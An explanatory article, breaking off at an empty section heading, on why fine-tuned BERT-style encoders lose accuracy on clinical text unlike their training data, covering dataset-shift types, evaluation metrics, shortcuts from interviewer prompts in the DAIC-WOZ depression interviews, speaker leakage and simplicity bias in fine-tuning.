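# Why fine-tuned BERT-style encoders fail on clinical text unlike their training data

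## What are BERT-style encoders, and what changes when clinical text changes?

BERT-style encoders are neural networks that turn text into vectors (lists of numbers), from which a small added layer can predict a label. Hospitals and researchers use them to sort health text, for instance by flagging interviews in which the speaker may be depressed or pulling cancer grades out of pathology reports. Google released the first, BERT, in 2018, and later relatives include RoBERTa, DeBERTa and many versions with extra medical training. These models can be very accurate on unseen text from the same collection as their training data and still do much worse on text from another clinic, another kind of speaker or another kind of document.

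Encoders are old by the standards of the field but are still heavily used. Clavié, Cooper and Warner (2025), in *It's All in The [MASK]*, attribute this largely to efficiency, since encoders can process large volumes of text with orders of magnitude less computation than large language models. Encoders account for most downloads from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and the most popular are still the original BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3, all from 2022 or earlier.

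### From words to vectors

An encoder first learns from ordinary, unlabelled text. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) used about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Its training procedure picks 15% of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in each passage at random, and the network must predict the originals from the surrounding text. The procedure replaces 80% of the picked tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The network therefore cannot tell which tokens it will have to predict, and must keep a usable representation of every one. It uses the words on both sides of a token to predict it, so the vector for "discharge" differs between a sentence about a wound and one about leaving hospital. The smaller of the two original models has 12 layers and 110 million weights, and represents each token as a vector of 768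 numbers.

The tokens come from a fixed vocabulary of about 30,000 entries. *Domain-Specific Language Model Pretraining for Biomedical Natural Language Processing* (Gu, Tinn and colleagues, 2020) describes the algorithm that builds such a vocabulary. The algorithm splits every word of a corpus into characters, then repeatedly joins two existing pieces into a new one until the vocabulary reaches its set size. It chooses the most frequent pair or, in BERT's variant, uses a likelihood criterion. Which words end up whole therefore depends on the corpus. BERT's vocabulary, built from Wikipedia and books, contains "diabetes" and "insulin" as whole words, but BERT splits "hypertension" into two pieces, "naloxone" into four (na, lo, xon, e) and "acetyltransferase" into seven, and few of those pieces have any medical meaning.

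Spelling mistakes have a similar effect on words that are in the vocabulary. The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports that Benamar and colleagues took 100 misspelt words from a French medical corpus and compared the tokens that two French versions of BERT produced for each with those for the correct spelling. The average similarity was 39%. If a patient misspells a drug name, the model may therefore receive fragments quite unlike anything in its training notes.

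BERT adds a special classification token to the start of every input, and that token's final vector (the CLS vector) serves as a summary of the whole text. An input can have at most 512 tokens. Splitting medical words into pieces makes a text reach that limit sooner, according to *AMMU* (2021), a survey of biomedical models. Clinical notes and conversations often exceed the limit. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (Sounack, Davis and colleagues, 2025) lists a Canadian set of 272 simulated respiratory interviews with 0.6 million tokens in total. That averages roughly 2,200 tokens per interview, about four times the limit.

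Developers can cut a long text off at token 512, so that the label depends only on the opening of the conversation, or divide it into chunks and combine the results. In *Assessing the Impact of the Quality of Textual Data on Feature Representation* (2025), the progress notes exceeded both 512 tokens and the 4,096 that a long-input model allows, and shortening them to fit led to poor classification. Some newer encoders, such as ModernBERT, accept 8,192 tokens.

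### Fine-tuning

Pretraining produces a network that predicts missing words. To make it a classifier, a developer adds one layer and continues training on labelled examples. The new layer is a table of weights, W, with one row for each label. The model multiplies the CLS vector, C, by each row and rescales the results to sum to one, which gives the label probabilities softmax(CWᵀ). For a two-way choice such as depressed or not depressed, W holds only 2 × 768 = 1,536 numbers, but training also adjusts all 110 million inherited weights, usually in two to four passes over the labelled data. Devlin and colleagues found that their larger model was sometimes unstable when the labelled set was small, as it usually is in health research.

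*Diagnosing Transformers* (Hsu, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2023) measures how much this second stage contributes, though on pathology reports rather than dialogue. The task was to predict four labels, including two tumour grades, from 2,907 prostate cancer reports from one Californian hospital system. With the pretrained weights frozen and only the last layer trained, BERT's average F1 (a score from 0 to 1, defined below) was 0.493, compared with 0.421 for a BERT with random weights trained the same way. Full fine-tuning raised the pretrained model's score to 0.924. General pretraining by itself therefore helped very little on this task, and nearly all the useful skill came from training the whole network on the labelled reports. This helps when the model is tested on reports from the same hospital, but it means that anything peculiar to those 2,907 reports could also shape the whole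 network.

### The texts

Health text comes in forms that have little in common beyond their subject. In a clinical interview, an interviewer works through questions and the participant answers aloud, as in the well-known DAIC-WOZ interviews, a research collection for studying depression. Counselling transcripts also record speech, but the conversation is looser and the therapist's reflections make up much of it. Patients' messages to a clinic are short, typed and usually ask for something, such as a refill or an appointment. Clinicians write notes for other clinicians in clipped phrases full of abbreviations, and describe the patient in the third person. Social media posts come from people who chose to post, and often the only evidence of a diagnosis is the writer's own statement.

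In *Where Does the Signal Live?*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) varied two of these differences, register (formal or telegraphic) and the density of abbreviations, when they used a language model to rewrite French medical web pages into training text for an encoder. They did this to expose the encoder to the same medical terms in several styles. Most medical encoders are trained on less varied text. Sounack and colleagues assembled 20 clinical datasets, about 2.8 billion tokens in all, with the aim of diversity. By their token counts, about 98% of that still comes from the MIMIC collections, which hold notes from a single Boston hospital. The two sets of simulated consultations contribute about 0.6 million tokens, so an encoder with "clinical" in its name may have been trained on almost no spoken consultations.

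### Three kinds of shift

If x is a text and y is its correct label, then p(x) describes how often each text occurs, p(y) gives the share of each label, and p(y|x) is the probability of a label given a particular text. Any difference between the training data and the data the model is used on is a difference in the joint distribution p(x, y), and researchers classify these differences by which of p(x), p(y) and p(y|x) have changed.

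In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes, but the distribution of labels given an input, p(y|x), does not. For example, a depression classifier trained on interviews with students might be used in a clinic for older adults. The transcripts would be about pain, sleep and bereavement instead of exams and flatmates, but a psychiatrist would give any particular transcript the same label in both settings.

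In label shift, p(y), the share of people with each label, changes while p(x|y), the way people with each label talk, stays the same. For example, a research team may recruit volunteers until a third of them are depressed. Far fewer patients in general practice are depressed, but those who are may talk like the depressed volunteers.

Concept shift changes p(y|x), meaning that the same text now deserves a different label. For example, the training labels might come from a questionnaire cut-off and the clinic's labels from a psychiatrist's diagnosis, so the same transcript could count as depressed in training but not in the clinic. Something similar happened with hospital records, when a widely used sepsis model from the records company Epic performed poorly in external tests. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2024), in *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites*, attribute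 part of that poor performance to a more careful definition of sepsis in the test data.

These types of shift overlap. If depression becomes rarer and nothing else changes, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of depression for any given transcript, so label shift changes p(y|x) as well. *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues, 2012) separates the types by causal direction. Where the inputs determine the label, as in credit card fraud, it uses the term covariate shift. Where the label produces the inputs, as a disease produces symptoms, it uses prior probability shift, its name for label shift, and in such problems it reserves "concept shift" for a change in p(x|y) with p(y) fixed. Diagnosis mostly belongs to the second group. The survey also found papers that define covariate shift as a change in p(y|x), which others hold constant, so readers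 have to check what a given paper means by the term.

### Three scores and one worked example

Most studies of these models report at least one of precision, recall and F1. For a given label, precision is the share of the model's positive predictions that are right, and recall (or sensitivity) is the share of true cases that the model finds. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one.

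**AUC**, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen true case a higher score than a randomly chosen non-case. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

**Expected calibration error** compares the model's stated confidence with its record. One sorts the n predictions into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence and computes

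ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where |Bₘ| is the number of predictions in the bin, acc(Bₘ) the share of them that are correct and conf(Bₘ) their average stated probability. A value of 0 means that statements made with 80% confidence come true 80% of the time, and likewise in every other bin. The result depends somewhat on how one draws the bins.

Under a pure label shift, precision can fall sharply while sensitivity and specificity stay the same. A depression classifier with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity finds 90% of people who are depressed and correctly clears 90% of those who are not. If 34% of 1,000 people are depressed, it finds 306 of the 340 and wrongly flags 66 of the other 660, so about 82% of its positive predictions are right (306 of 372). If only 5% are depressed, it finds 45 of the 50 and wrongly flags 95 of the other 950, so about 32% are right (45 of 140).

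| Share depressed | Positive predictions that are right | Accuracy | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | 82% | 90% | 0.89 |
| 5% | 32% | 90% | 0.71 |

The classifier itself has not changed. Its AUC is the same in both settings because AUC depends only on how the scores are spread within each group, and its accuracy is also the same. But its macro F1 is 0.18 lower, and its probabilities are no longer calibrated. If the model keeps the probabilities that were correct at 34% prevalence (82% for a positive prediction, about 95% for a negative one), its expected calibration error rises from 0 to about 0.11. This is the easiest of the failures to repair. Someone who knows the new prevalence can multiply the odds by (5/95) ÷ (34/66), which gives the correct probability of 32% for a positive prediction. This correction works only if sensitivity and specificity stay at 90%, which requires depressed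 people in the new setting to talk like those in the old one.

### Why the score alone does not give the cause

That condition seldom holds, because settings differ in several ways at once. Moving from research interviews to patients' messages changes the form of the text, the share of depressed people and very probably the source of the labels. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought in 2012 that simultaneous changes in p(x) and p(y|x) were rarer than changes in only one of them. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, argue that real shifts combine the two, and the clinical cases support that view.

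Chest X-rays offer a well-documented example. In *Deployment and validation of an AI system for detecting abnormal chest radiographs*, F1 fell from 0.831 to 0.653 when the system moved from its training setting to a hospital. The share of abnormal images was 48.4% in the training set but 27.9% at the hospital, the mix of machines was different, and the hospital's radiologists may have had clinical information beyond the image when they labelled it. If the system's sensitivity and specificity were equal, and the first test had the same mix as the training set, the lower share of abnormal images would by itself have reduced F1 to about 0.74. The other changes would then account for the remaining half of the fall, but the two F1 scores aren't enough to work out how much each contributed. A fall in performance also doesn't always mean that the data have shifted. Lasko and colleagues suspect that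 a noticeable part of the reported failures at new sites is unrecognised overfitting, where a model has learned chance patterns in its training set and would have done badly even on new data from the same place.

Splitting a fall into parts takes more than two scores. Singh, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Who experiences large model decay and why?*, set out the usual arithmetic. Let Z₀(x) be the model's average error on text x under the old relation between text and label, and Z₁(x) its average error under the new one. The rise in error is then

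E₁[Z₁] − E₀[Z₀] = (E₁[Z₀] − E₀[Z₀]) + E₁[Z₁ − Z₀]

where E₀ averages over the old texts and E₁ over the new. The first term is the part due to different texts, and the second the part due to different labels for the same text. A ten-point rise fits ten and zero, zero and ten, or fifteen and minus five. An average can hide a great deal as well. Singh and colleagues give the example of a readmission model with 85% accuracy in one hospital and 83% in another, a gap that looks harmless and could still contain a serious loss for one group of patients.

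E₁[Z₀], the error on new texts under the old labelling, is hard to estimate because the old setting may never have produced such texts. Cai and colleagues therefore compare p(y|x) only where the two collections overlap. They train a second classifier to tell old inputs from new and give the most weight to those it cannot confidently place. This works well enough for census data from two American states. But almost any classifier could easily tell interview transcripts from clinicians' notes, which leaves very little overlap on which to compare the labels. A developer who wants to know whether the meaning of "depressed" has changed between the two will have to get some of the new texts labelled by the old rules.

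## How can a model score well on a health dialogue corpus without learning the clinical task?

A model can score well on the most widely used collection of depression interviews without seeing anything the patients said. A good score there therefore doesn't show that the model learned something about the illness, though comparisons between an old setting and a new one assume that it did.

### The DAIC-WOZ interviews

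DAIC-WOZ, the "Wizard of Oz" part of the Distress Analysis Interview Corpus, contains 189 interviews in North American English between a participant and Ellie, an animated character on a screen. According to *Automatic depression severity assessment with deep learning using parameter-efficient tuning*, two clinicians in another room chose Ellie's questions, replies and gestures during each interview, although Ellie appeared autonomous. They worked from a fixed list of 191 prompts, which ranged from general questions to "uh huh" and "that's great".

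The interviews opened with background and hobbies and went on to sleep and mood. Ellie also asked about any history of depression or post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Only participants who reported either condition got further questions about their treatment and recovery. The questions in a transcript therefore show how the participant answered some of them.

The labels come from the PHQ-8, an eight-item questionnaire that participants fill in themselves. Scores run from 0 to 24, and 10 or more counts as depressed. *Multi-view graph-based interview representation to improve depression level estimation* notes that 56 of the 189 participants are depressed by that rule, though only four are severely so (above 20). The corpus has an official split of 107 training, 35 development and 47 test interviews. A developer fits the model on the training interviews, compares versions of it on the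 development interviews, and should use the test interviews only once, at the end.

Much research depends on these few people. *A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (Ishikawa and Duke, 2026) cites a review in which 73 of 131 performance estimates for language-based depression detection came from DAIC-WOZ or a corpus derived from it.

### Predicting depression from the questions alone

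Burdisso, Reyes-Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *DAIC-WOZ*, fine-tuned a Longformer, a BERT variant that accepts long inputs, because the participant's side of an average interview runs to about 1,600 tokens, three times BERT's limit. They trained one copy on the participants' words and another on Ellie's prompts, then tested both on the 35 development interviews. The copy trained on prompts reached a macro F1 of 0.84, compared with 0.72 for the copy trained on participants' words.

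They repeated the comparison with a graph convolutional network, a simpler model that links words to the interviews containing them and ignores word order. It scored 0.85 on participants' words and 0.88 on prompts. When they counted a person as depressed only if both networks agreed, the score rose to 0.90, then the best text-only result on the corpus.

To locate the signal, the researchers split each interview in half and trained the Longformer on one half at a time. Trained on Ellie's prompts, it scored 0.60 with the first half and 0.84 with the second, the same as with the whole interview. Trained on the participants' words, it scored 0.67 with the first half and 0.73 with the second, a much smaller difference.

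Ellie asks about past mental health problems in the second half of the interview. The graph network gives every word a probability of belonging to the depressed group, so the researchers could see which prompts it relied on. In one interview, it used only four questions from the second half. It gave no weight to "Have you been diagnosed with depression?", which makes sense because Ellie may ask anyone that question. The useful prompts were those that follow a yes, such as whether the participant still goes to therapy.

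These prompts are easy for a classifier to learn because Ellie's side of the training interviews uses only 232 different words, against 5,858 on the participants' side. What the model learns from them also differs slightly from what it is supposed to detect. The PHQ-8 covers the previous two weeks, but the follow-up questions go to people who have ever had a diagnosis, and the participant in that interview was diagnosed at about age ten.

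### The same test on E-DAIC and ANDROIDS

Two years later, Watawana, Burdisso and colleagues (2026), in *When Consistency Becomes Bias*, ran the comparison on two more corpora and added held-out test sets. E-DAIC extends DAIC-WOZ to 275 interviews. The paper describes the E-DAIC interviewer as fully automatic, but this is true of only part of the corpus. Hamza-Cherif and Settouti (2026), in *Leakage-Free Multimodal Depression Screening*, note that E-DAIC reuses the Wizard-of-Oz sessions, and they could draw only 86 eligible new participants from it. E-DAIC is therefore at best a partly independent check. They also found 20 people officially labeled "not depressed" despite PHQ-8 scores of 10 or more.

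ANDROIDS, a separate corpus, contains interviews with 116 Italian speakers, 64 of them diagnosed with depression by a clinician. The interviewers were told to say as little as possible.

| Model and corpus | Patient's words, development | Patient's words, test | Interviewer's prompts, development | Interviewer's prompts, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longformer, DAIC-WOZ | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
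| Graph network, DAIC-WOZ | 0.85 | 0.59 | 0.88 | 0.62 |
| Longformer, E-DAIC | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Longformer, ANDROIDS | 0.79 | no separate test set | 0.98 | no separate test set |

All figures are macro F1, and those for ANDROIDS are averages over five rounds of training, each tested on a different fifth of the speakers.

The clearest result is on ANDROIDS. The Longformer reached a macro F1 of 0.98 when given only the interviewer's side, misclassifying two or three of the 116 speakers, but 0.79 when given only the patient's, with about 24 mistakes. A gap that wide is very unlikely to be chance. The predictive prompts asked about family, work and how the past week had gone.

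It is less clear why such sparse prompts separate the groups so well. An interviewer who knows which speakers are patients may word prompts differently for them, but the study did not test this. The transcripts may also have contributed. ANDROIDS has no official transcripts and E-DAIC has them only for participants, so the researchers treated the stretches between participants' utterances as interviewer speech and ran a speech recogniser on them. In one E-DAIC extract, the resulting interviewer text includes "Thanks for watching!", a typical output of that recogniser when the audio is nearly silent. If this happens often, the interviewer text also reflects how long people paused, and depressed people tend to pause for longer.

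The held-out tests gave mixed results. On DAIC-WOZ, the interviewer-only Longformer fell from 0.73 to 0.53, while the patient-only one barely moved, from 0.71 to 0.68. On E-DAIC, the patient-only model fell from 0.67 to 0.40, while the interviewer-only model still scored 0.56. The per-class scores imply that the patient-only model classified 27 of the 56 E-DAIC test participants correctly, about chance level. Watawana and colleagues suggest that a model that uses context, like the Longformer, may partly resist the prompt shortcut. Only the DAIC-WOZ result fits that suggestion.

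### What 35 interviews can establish

The two papers report different scores for nominally the same experiment. A Longformer given only the interviewer's turns scored 0.84 on the DAIC-WOZ development interviews in 2024 and 0.73 in 2026. The set-ups differed somewhat, since the first paper used a small Longformer and the second reported the better of two sizes. But the gap looks much smaller when measured in number of people.

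The development set has 12 depressed participants and 23 others, so the number of interviews each model classified correctly can be calculated from the published F1 scores for each class. In 2024, the prompt model got 30 of 35 right and the patient model got 26. In 2026, they got 27 and 26. The later paper presents its result as a reproduction of the earlier one. The prompt model did still do better, but its lead shrank from four interviews to one.

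The 95% Wilson confidence interval is 0.71 to 0.94 for the prompt model, which got 30 of 35 interviews right, and 0.58 to 0.86 for the patient model, which got 26 right. Both models were tested on the same interviews, which allows a slightly sharper comparison. But even in the most favourable case, where the prompt model was right on every interview the patient model got right plus four more, a sign test on those four gives p = 0.125.

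The held-out set of 47 people is hardly better. The DAIC-WOZ test scores imply that the patient-only Longformer found 7 of the 14 depressed people and the interviewer-only one found 3, again a difference of four people.

The DAIC-WOZ scores alone would be weak evidence that models do better with the interviewer's prompts than with the patients' words. Other evidence makes the case for a shortcut stronger. The signal is concentrated in one part of the interview, the prompts concerned have an obvious link to earlier answers, and the effect also appears in a corpus in another language, where it is too large to be explained by chance. The interviewer-only model also does about as well as a model given all of the patient's words, which is enough to show that a good score on this corpus need not depend on what the patient says.

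Published scores seldom show how much results vary between training runs. Danylenko and Unold (2025), in *Common Pitfalls and Recommendations for Use of Machine Learning*, examined 66 papers that estimate depression severity on DAIC-WOZ. In 54 of them, the researchers trained the model only once, although the random starting point of training can change the score.

### The case for keeping the questions

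Several research groups have deliberately included Ellie's prompts in their models' input. According to Burdisso and colleagues, these groups argue that the questions provide context that helps a model pick out the important parts of the answers. This is plausible, because "Not really" means something different after a question about trouble sleeping than after one about enjoying time with friends. A psychiatrist reading a transcript would want both sides. Follow-up questions also reflect what the patient has just disclosed. Published models given both sides have tended to score higher than models given only the participant's side.

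The score does not show whether a gain from prompts comes from context or from the shortcut. If prompts were useful only as context, they would be nearly useless alone, but they remain useful on their own to a fine-tuned model. Neither of the two studies led from Idiap, a Swiss institute, fully settles the matter, because neither trained a single Longformer on questions and answers together. The 2024 study combined two separate models by a vote, and neither model received both the question and the answer.

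Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, asked 11 open language models that had never trained on the DAIC-WOZ interviews to rate them for depressive symptoms. Given only the interviewer's speech, the typical model reached an AUC of 0.59, a little above chance, which is roughly what a reader can infer from the questions without knowing the corpus. AUC and F1 are different measures, so this figure can't be compared directly with the F1 of 0.84. Still, it suggests that most of what a fine-tuned model learns from the interviewer's prompts is how this particular script relates to these particular labels.

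Ishikawa and Duke have a language model read the whole conversation, with no training on E-DAIC labels, and they pass only its estimated probability of depression to the classifier that they do train. That classifier never receives the wording or order of the prompts, so it can't learn the script. This keeps the questions as context at a much lower risk. Combined with text features from the participant's side, the estimate reached a macro F1 of 0.723 when they tested on each participant in turn and trained on the rest. For an encoder fine-tuned directly on both sides of a few dozen or a few hundred interviews, the higher score is not good evidence of better clinical judgement. This applies to a lot of existing work, since 28 of the 66 papers that Danylenko and Unold examined used interviewer turns, and another 17 did not make clear whether they did.

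Participants' answers can still reveal the interviewer's questions after the prompts are removed. "I stopped going to therapy" carries much the same information as the question that led to it. Timing may carry some of this information too. In *Can Conversational Temporal Dynamics Improve Depression Detection in Dyads?*, Kang, Chou and colleagues (2026) built a classifier from 24 measures of how long each person spoke and how quickly the other replied. On the held-out test, it matched a RoBERTa model that used participants' words, with both scoring 0.631. The researchers caution that the timing of Ellie's turns may partly reflect which prompts the hidden operators chose.

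### The same speaker in training and test

Researchers with few interviews often cut each one into short segments to get more training examples. If they then divide the segments at random, pieces of the same interview end up in both the training and the test set, a problem called speaker leakage. Since each participant has one label, a model can label a test segment correctly by recognising the participant from the training set.

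A model can score higher when the same people appear in its training and test data. The cleanest measurement of this effect uses the DAIC-WOZ audio recordings, not the transcripts. *Who is Speaking or Who is Depressed?* (Yeh, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares two training sets of 5,117 audio segments each, using the same 714 test segments from 38 people. One training set excluded those people, and the other included different segments of their speech. A fine-tuned speech model classified 97.65% of the test segments correctly when it had been trained on the speakers and 58.74% when it had not. About 70% of the corpus's participants are not depressed, so the second figure is poor. When the training set included the test speakers, the researchers could also identify the speaker from the model's internal representation 91% of the time, against 2.6% by chance.

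Text reveals less about a speaker's identity than audio does. Danylenko and Unold fine-tuned RoBERTa to predict PHQ-8 scores from single utterances, with and without speaker leakage, and measured R², the share of the variation in scores that a model explains. Always guessing the average gives an R² of zero, and a negative value is worse. Validation R² averaged −0.24 without leakage and about zero with it, but leakage made no difference on new people. In the same experiment on audio, leakage raised R² from −0.25 to 0.26. So leakage is a smaller problem for an encoder on short transcribed utterances, although RoBERTa never beat guessing the average, so this test had little performance for leakage to inflate.

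Longer records of one person's writing are probably more revealing. *Can We Assess Mental Health through Social Media and Smart Devices?* (Tsakalidis, Liakata and colleagues, 2018) re-examined studies that predicted daily mood from phones and messages, using data that included about 111,000 private messages from 30 people. Most earlier work had put days from the same people in both the training and test data. When the evaluation matched real use, the models barely beat very simple baselines, such as always predicting the most common answer.

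Counselling collections have the same weakness. One client usually attends many sessions, and one therapist sees many clients, so a random split by session puts the same clients and therapists in both the training and test sets.

A model trained on a patient's data has a legitimate use in monitoring people a clinic already treats, which is why Yeh and colleagues call their overlapping condition "repeated diagnosis." But a corpus with one interview and one label per person can't show whether such a model would detect a patient getting better or worse, because a model that repeated the old label would score just as well.

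Estimates of how common the error is vary. Danylenko and Unold confirmed it in 6 of the 66 papers they reviewed and could not rule it out in 16 more. In *The Illusion of Detection*, Sha, Qualter and colleagues classified 12 of 25 audio studies as leaked or at high risk. Their count includes two papers flagged only because their training and validation curves looked too similar, so it is probably an upper estimate.

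Leakage can also enter through synthetic data. MixUp, for example, creates new training examples by blending two real ones. When Hamza-Cherif and Settouti deliberately used data from held-out participants as one of the two sources, macro F1 rose by 27 to 33 percentage points. With the participants kept separate, their model combining text, face and voice scored 0.53.

### Choosing models on the development set

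DAIC-WOZ became popular through the Audio/Visual Emotion Challenge (AVEC), a research competition whose organisers withheld the test labels. Researchers outside the competition therefore reported results on the 35 development interviews, and the practice has continued. Only 20 of the 66 papers in Danylenko and Unold's review report a held-out test.

Researchers use those same 35 interviews to choose the model. Burdisso and colleagues tried 100 combinations of settings for each model and reported the best score, which reflects luck as well as quality. If ten models were each right 74% of the time and made their mistakes independently, each would get about 26 of the 35 interviews right on average, but the best of the ten would typically get about 30. That difference of about four interviews is as large as the gap between the two Longformers of 2024. Variants of one network tend to fail on the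 same people, so the real inflation is smaller, and both Longformers benefited from the same search.

Kang and colleagues excluded ten sessions with documented faults, such as transcripts misaligned with the audio, which left 33 development and 45 test interviews. Their best system, which combined RoBERTa with the timing measures, scored 0.804 on the development set but 0.669 on the test set, which contained new people. The 95% intervals were 0.64 to 0.94 and 0.51 to 0.81, so even a drop this large could be due to chance. They also note that reported scores for recent speech models are 0.80 to 0.83 on the development set, while held-out results in other recent work are mostly between the mid-0.50s and the high 0.60s.

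A larger official test set doesn't solve this problem, as Ishikawa and Duke found on E-DAIC. They trained 96 model configurations and ranked them twice, once by cross-validation on the 219 non-test participants and once on the 56 official test participants. The configuration that ranked first in cross-validation was 20th on the test set, and the test winner had ranked 41st in cross-validation. When they redrew the test participants at random with replacement, the test winner stayed in first place only 32.3% of the time. A lead of a few points on this test set is therefore very weak evidence that one model is better than another.

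### Labels tied to where people came from

If a corpus recruits from groups with different rates of depression, a model can use any trace of the group to help predict the label. The DAIC-WOZ team recruited US military veterans and members of the general public in Greater Los Angeles. Sha and colleagues expect the veterans to be in particularly poor mental health. If they are right, mentions of deployment or a veterans' hospital would raise a model's score on this corpus but would be of little use in an ordinary clinic. None of the studies discussed here measured how much a text encoder gains from such cues.

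Indirect evidence suggests that the DAIC-WOZ interviews can't be used to distinguish depression from related conditions. Lin reports a rank correlation of 0.84 between PHQ-8 scores and PTSD severity in this corpus, so a model that picked up only signs of trauma would look like a good detector of depression.

Sex is a similar cue. In the training set, 17 of 44 women (39%) and 14 of 63 men (22%) are depressed, according to *Gender Bias in Depression Detection Using Audio Features* (2020). Some of this gap reflects the general population, where depression is more common in women. But the size of the gap in the training set also depends on who volunteered, and a model that relies on sex will flag more women whatever they say.

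ANDROIDS comes closer to the doctor-patient case. It matches controls to patients by gender, age and education, which removes those cues, but it could not match on being a psychiatric patient because that is the label. The patients have a clinician's diagnosis and the controls were recruited as healthy, so a model can separate them by anything that goes with being in treatment, such as time off work, as well as by low mood. General practitioners have a harder problem with undiagnosed patients, and the corpus has no such group.

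Ishikawa and Duke reproduced a public system for ANDROIDS that combines a fine-tuned Italian BERT with a voice model and scores 0.955 on the corpus. The system did much worse when they ran it unchanged on interviews from elsewhere. Those interviews were also in other languages, so the drop can't be attributed to recruitment alone.

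## Why does fine-tuning favour cues that do not transfer?

Fine-tuning adjusts an encoder's weights to reduce its average loss on the labelled training texts. The usual loss for a single text is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the correct label, so the loss is near zero for a confident right answer and large for a confident wrong one. The loss does not depend on why the label is correct. If the interviewer's follow-up questions predict depression better than the patient's account of their sleep, a model that relies on the questions has the lower loss, and training moves the weights towards that model.

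Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, formalises this for fake-news detection. Each article has content that bears on whether the story is true, and a house style that reflects its publisher. The corpus took its true and fake articles from different publishers, so style predicts the label very well. Minimising loss on such a corpus does not favour content over style, and a larger network or more articles collected the same way would not change that.

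### An example with two cues

Suppose half the people in a corpus are depressed and every transcript contains two cues. A clinical cue, such as how the person describes their sleep, indicates the correct label 80% of the time. A script cue, such as a particular follow-up question, indicates it 95% of the time. Among depressed people, and among those who are not depressed, the two cues' errors are independent.

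Bayes' rule then gives the best possible classifier for this corpus. The script cue multiplies the odds of the label it indicates by 95/5 = 19, and the clinical cue multiplies them by 80/20 = 4. When the two conflict, the odds are 19/4 = 4.75 to 1 for the script cue's label, a probability of 83%. The clinical cue therefore affects the classifier's confidence but never its decision, so the classifier always follows the script cue and is right 95% of the time.

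Now suppose a clinic uses the classifier on unscripted conversations, where the script cue is right only half the time, at random. The clinical cue works as well as before.

| | Stated confidence | Share of people, corpus | Accuracy, corpus | Share of people, clinic | Accuracy, clinic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cues agree | 99% | 77% | 99% | 50% | 80% |
| Cues conflict | 83% | 23% | 83% | 50% | 20% |
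| Everyone | 95% in the corpus, 91% in the clinic | 100% | 95% | 100% | 50% |

Accuracy falls from 95% on the original corpus to 50% on the new text, while average confidence falls only to 91%. A classifier that used the clinical cue alone would have been right 80% of the time on both. But it would have scored 15 points lower than the fine-tuned model on any held-out test from the original corpus, so a developer choosing by that test would have rejected it.

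### Why the easier cue comes first

The best classifier in this example does at least use the clinical cue to set its confidence. An encoder may never get that far. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes the reason: examples that a network already classifies well produce very small gradients, so they do little to make it learn anything further. (The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and training moves weights in proportion to it.)

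A logistic regression on the two cues illustrates the effect. With both weights at zero, the gradient is 0.45 for the script cue and 0.30 for the clinical cue. Once the model has fully learned the script cue, the gradient for the clinical cue falls to 0.057, less than a fifth of its starting value. Half of that remainder comes from the 5% of people for whom the script cue is wrong, which would be about five interviews in a training set the size of DAIC-WOZ's.

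Whether a network uses a cue depends on the cue's accuracy and its availability, meaning how easily the network can extract it from the input, as *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) puts it in summarising earlier work. A stock question is much more available than low mood spread over twenty minutes of talk. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) proves a version of this for a simplified network, which learns the shortcut first if the shortcut's signal, after a discount for the training examples on which it misleads, is still stronger than the real cue's. A network can therefore learn a shortcut first even when the shortcut is less accurate than the real cue.

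More data may help. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, where a network adopts a more complex feature only if the feature saves more bits in describing the labels than it takes to describe the feature itself. That saving grows with the number of examples. In the two-cue example, adding the clinical cue to the script cue lowers the average loss from 0.199 to 0.160, which saves about 6 bits over 107 interviews. The network should therefore learn the clinical cue only if describing it takes fewer than about 6 extra bits. Pretraining probably reduces the number of bits needed, because it has already taught the encoder a good deal about words for sleep and mood. The theory also implies that when the unreliable cue is the complex one, more data makes the network more likely to learn it.

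*When Data Imbalance Helps* describes another way a network can overcome a shortcut. Once the network has thoroughly learned the shortcut, the few examples that contradict it supply most of the remaining gradient, and a capable enough network can then learn the real cue. This works only if the real cue predicts the training labels better than the shortcut does. It doesn't in the example above, so a network that had learned both cues perfectly would still follow the script.

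Recent tests on general text show fine-tuned encoders relying on shortcuts of this kind. *UNMASK* (2026) examined BERT and RoBERTa models trained on MNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs in which the model must judge whether the first sentence implies the second. Removing the words that the two sentences shared lowered the models' probability for "implies" by 15 points on average, in both architectures and all three training runs. Removing words can also change what a sentence means, so part of this drop may be a correct response to the changed meaning.

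In Verma's audit, a stronger model did not avoid the problem. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, beat a simple word-counting model on held-out articles, with an F1 of 0.9993. On articles about new topics, it lost 12.9 points of average precision (a measure of ranking), while the simpler model lost 5.2. DistilBERT's F1 of 0.9995 on the validation articles did not reveal this weakness.

For health dialogue, the best evidence is the work on interviewer prompts described above, which shows that a strong cue of this kind exists and that encoders can use it. Not every clinical task has such a cue. *Automating surgical procedure extraction for society of surgeons adult cardiac surgery registry* trained a BERT model on surgical notes from one hospital, and the model did about as well at others in the same health system. Surgical notes usually state which operation the surgeon performed, so the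 most predictive cue is probably also the right one.

### Why equal scores can hide different models

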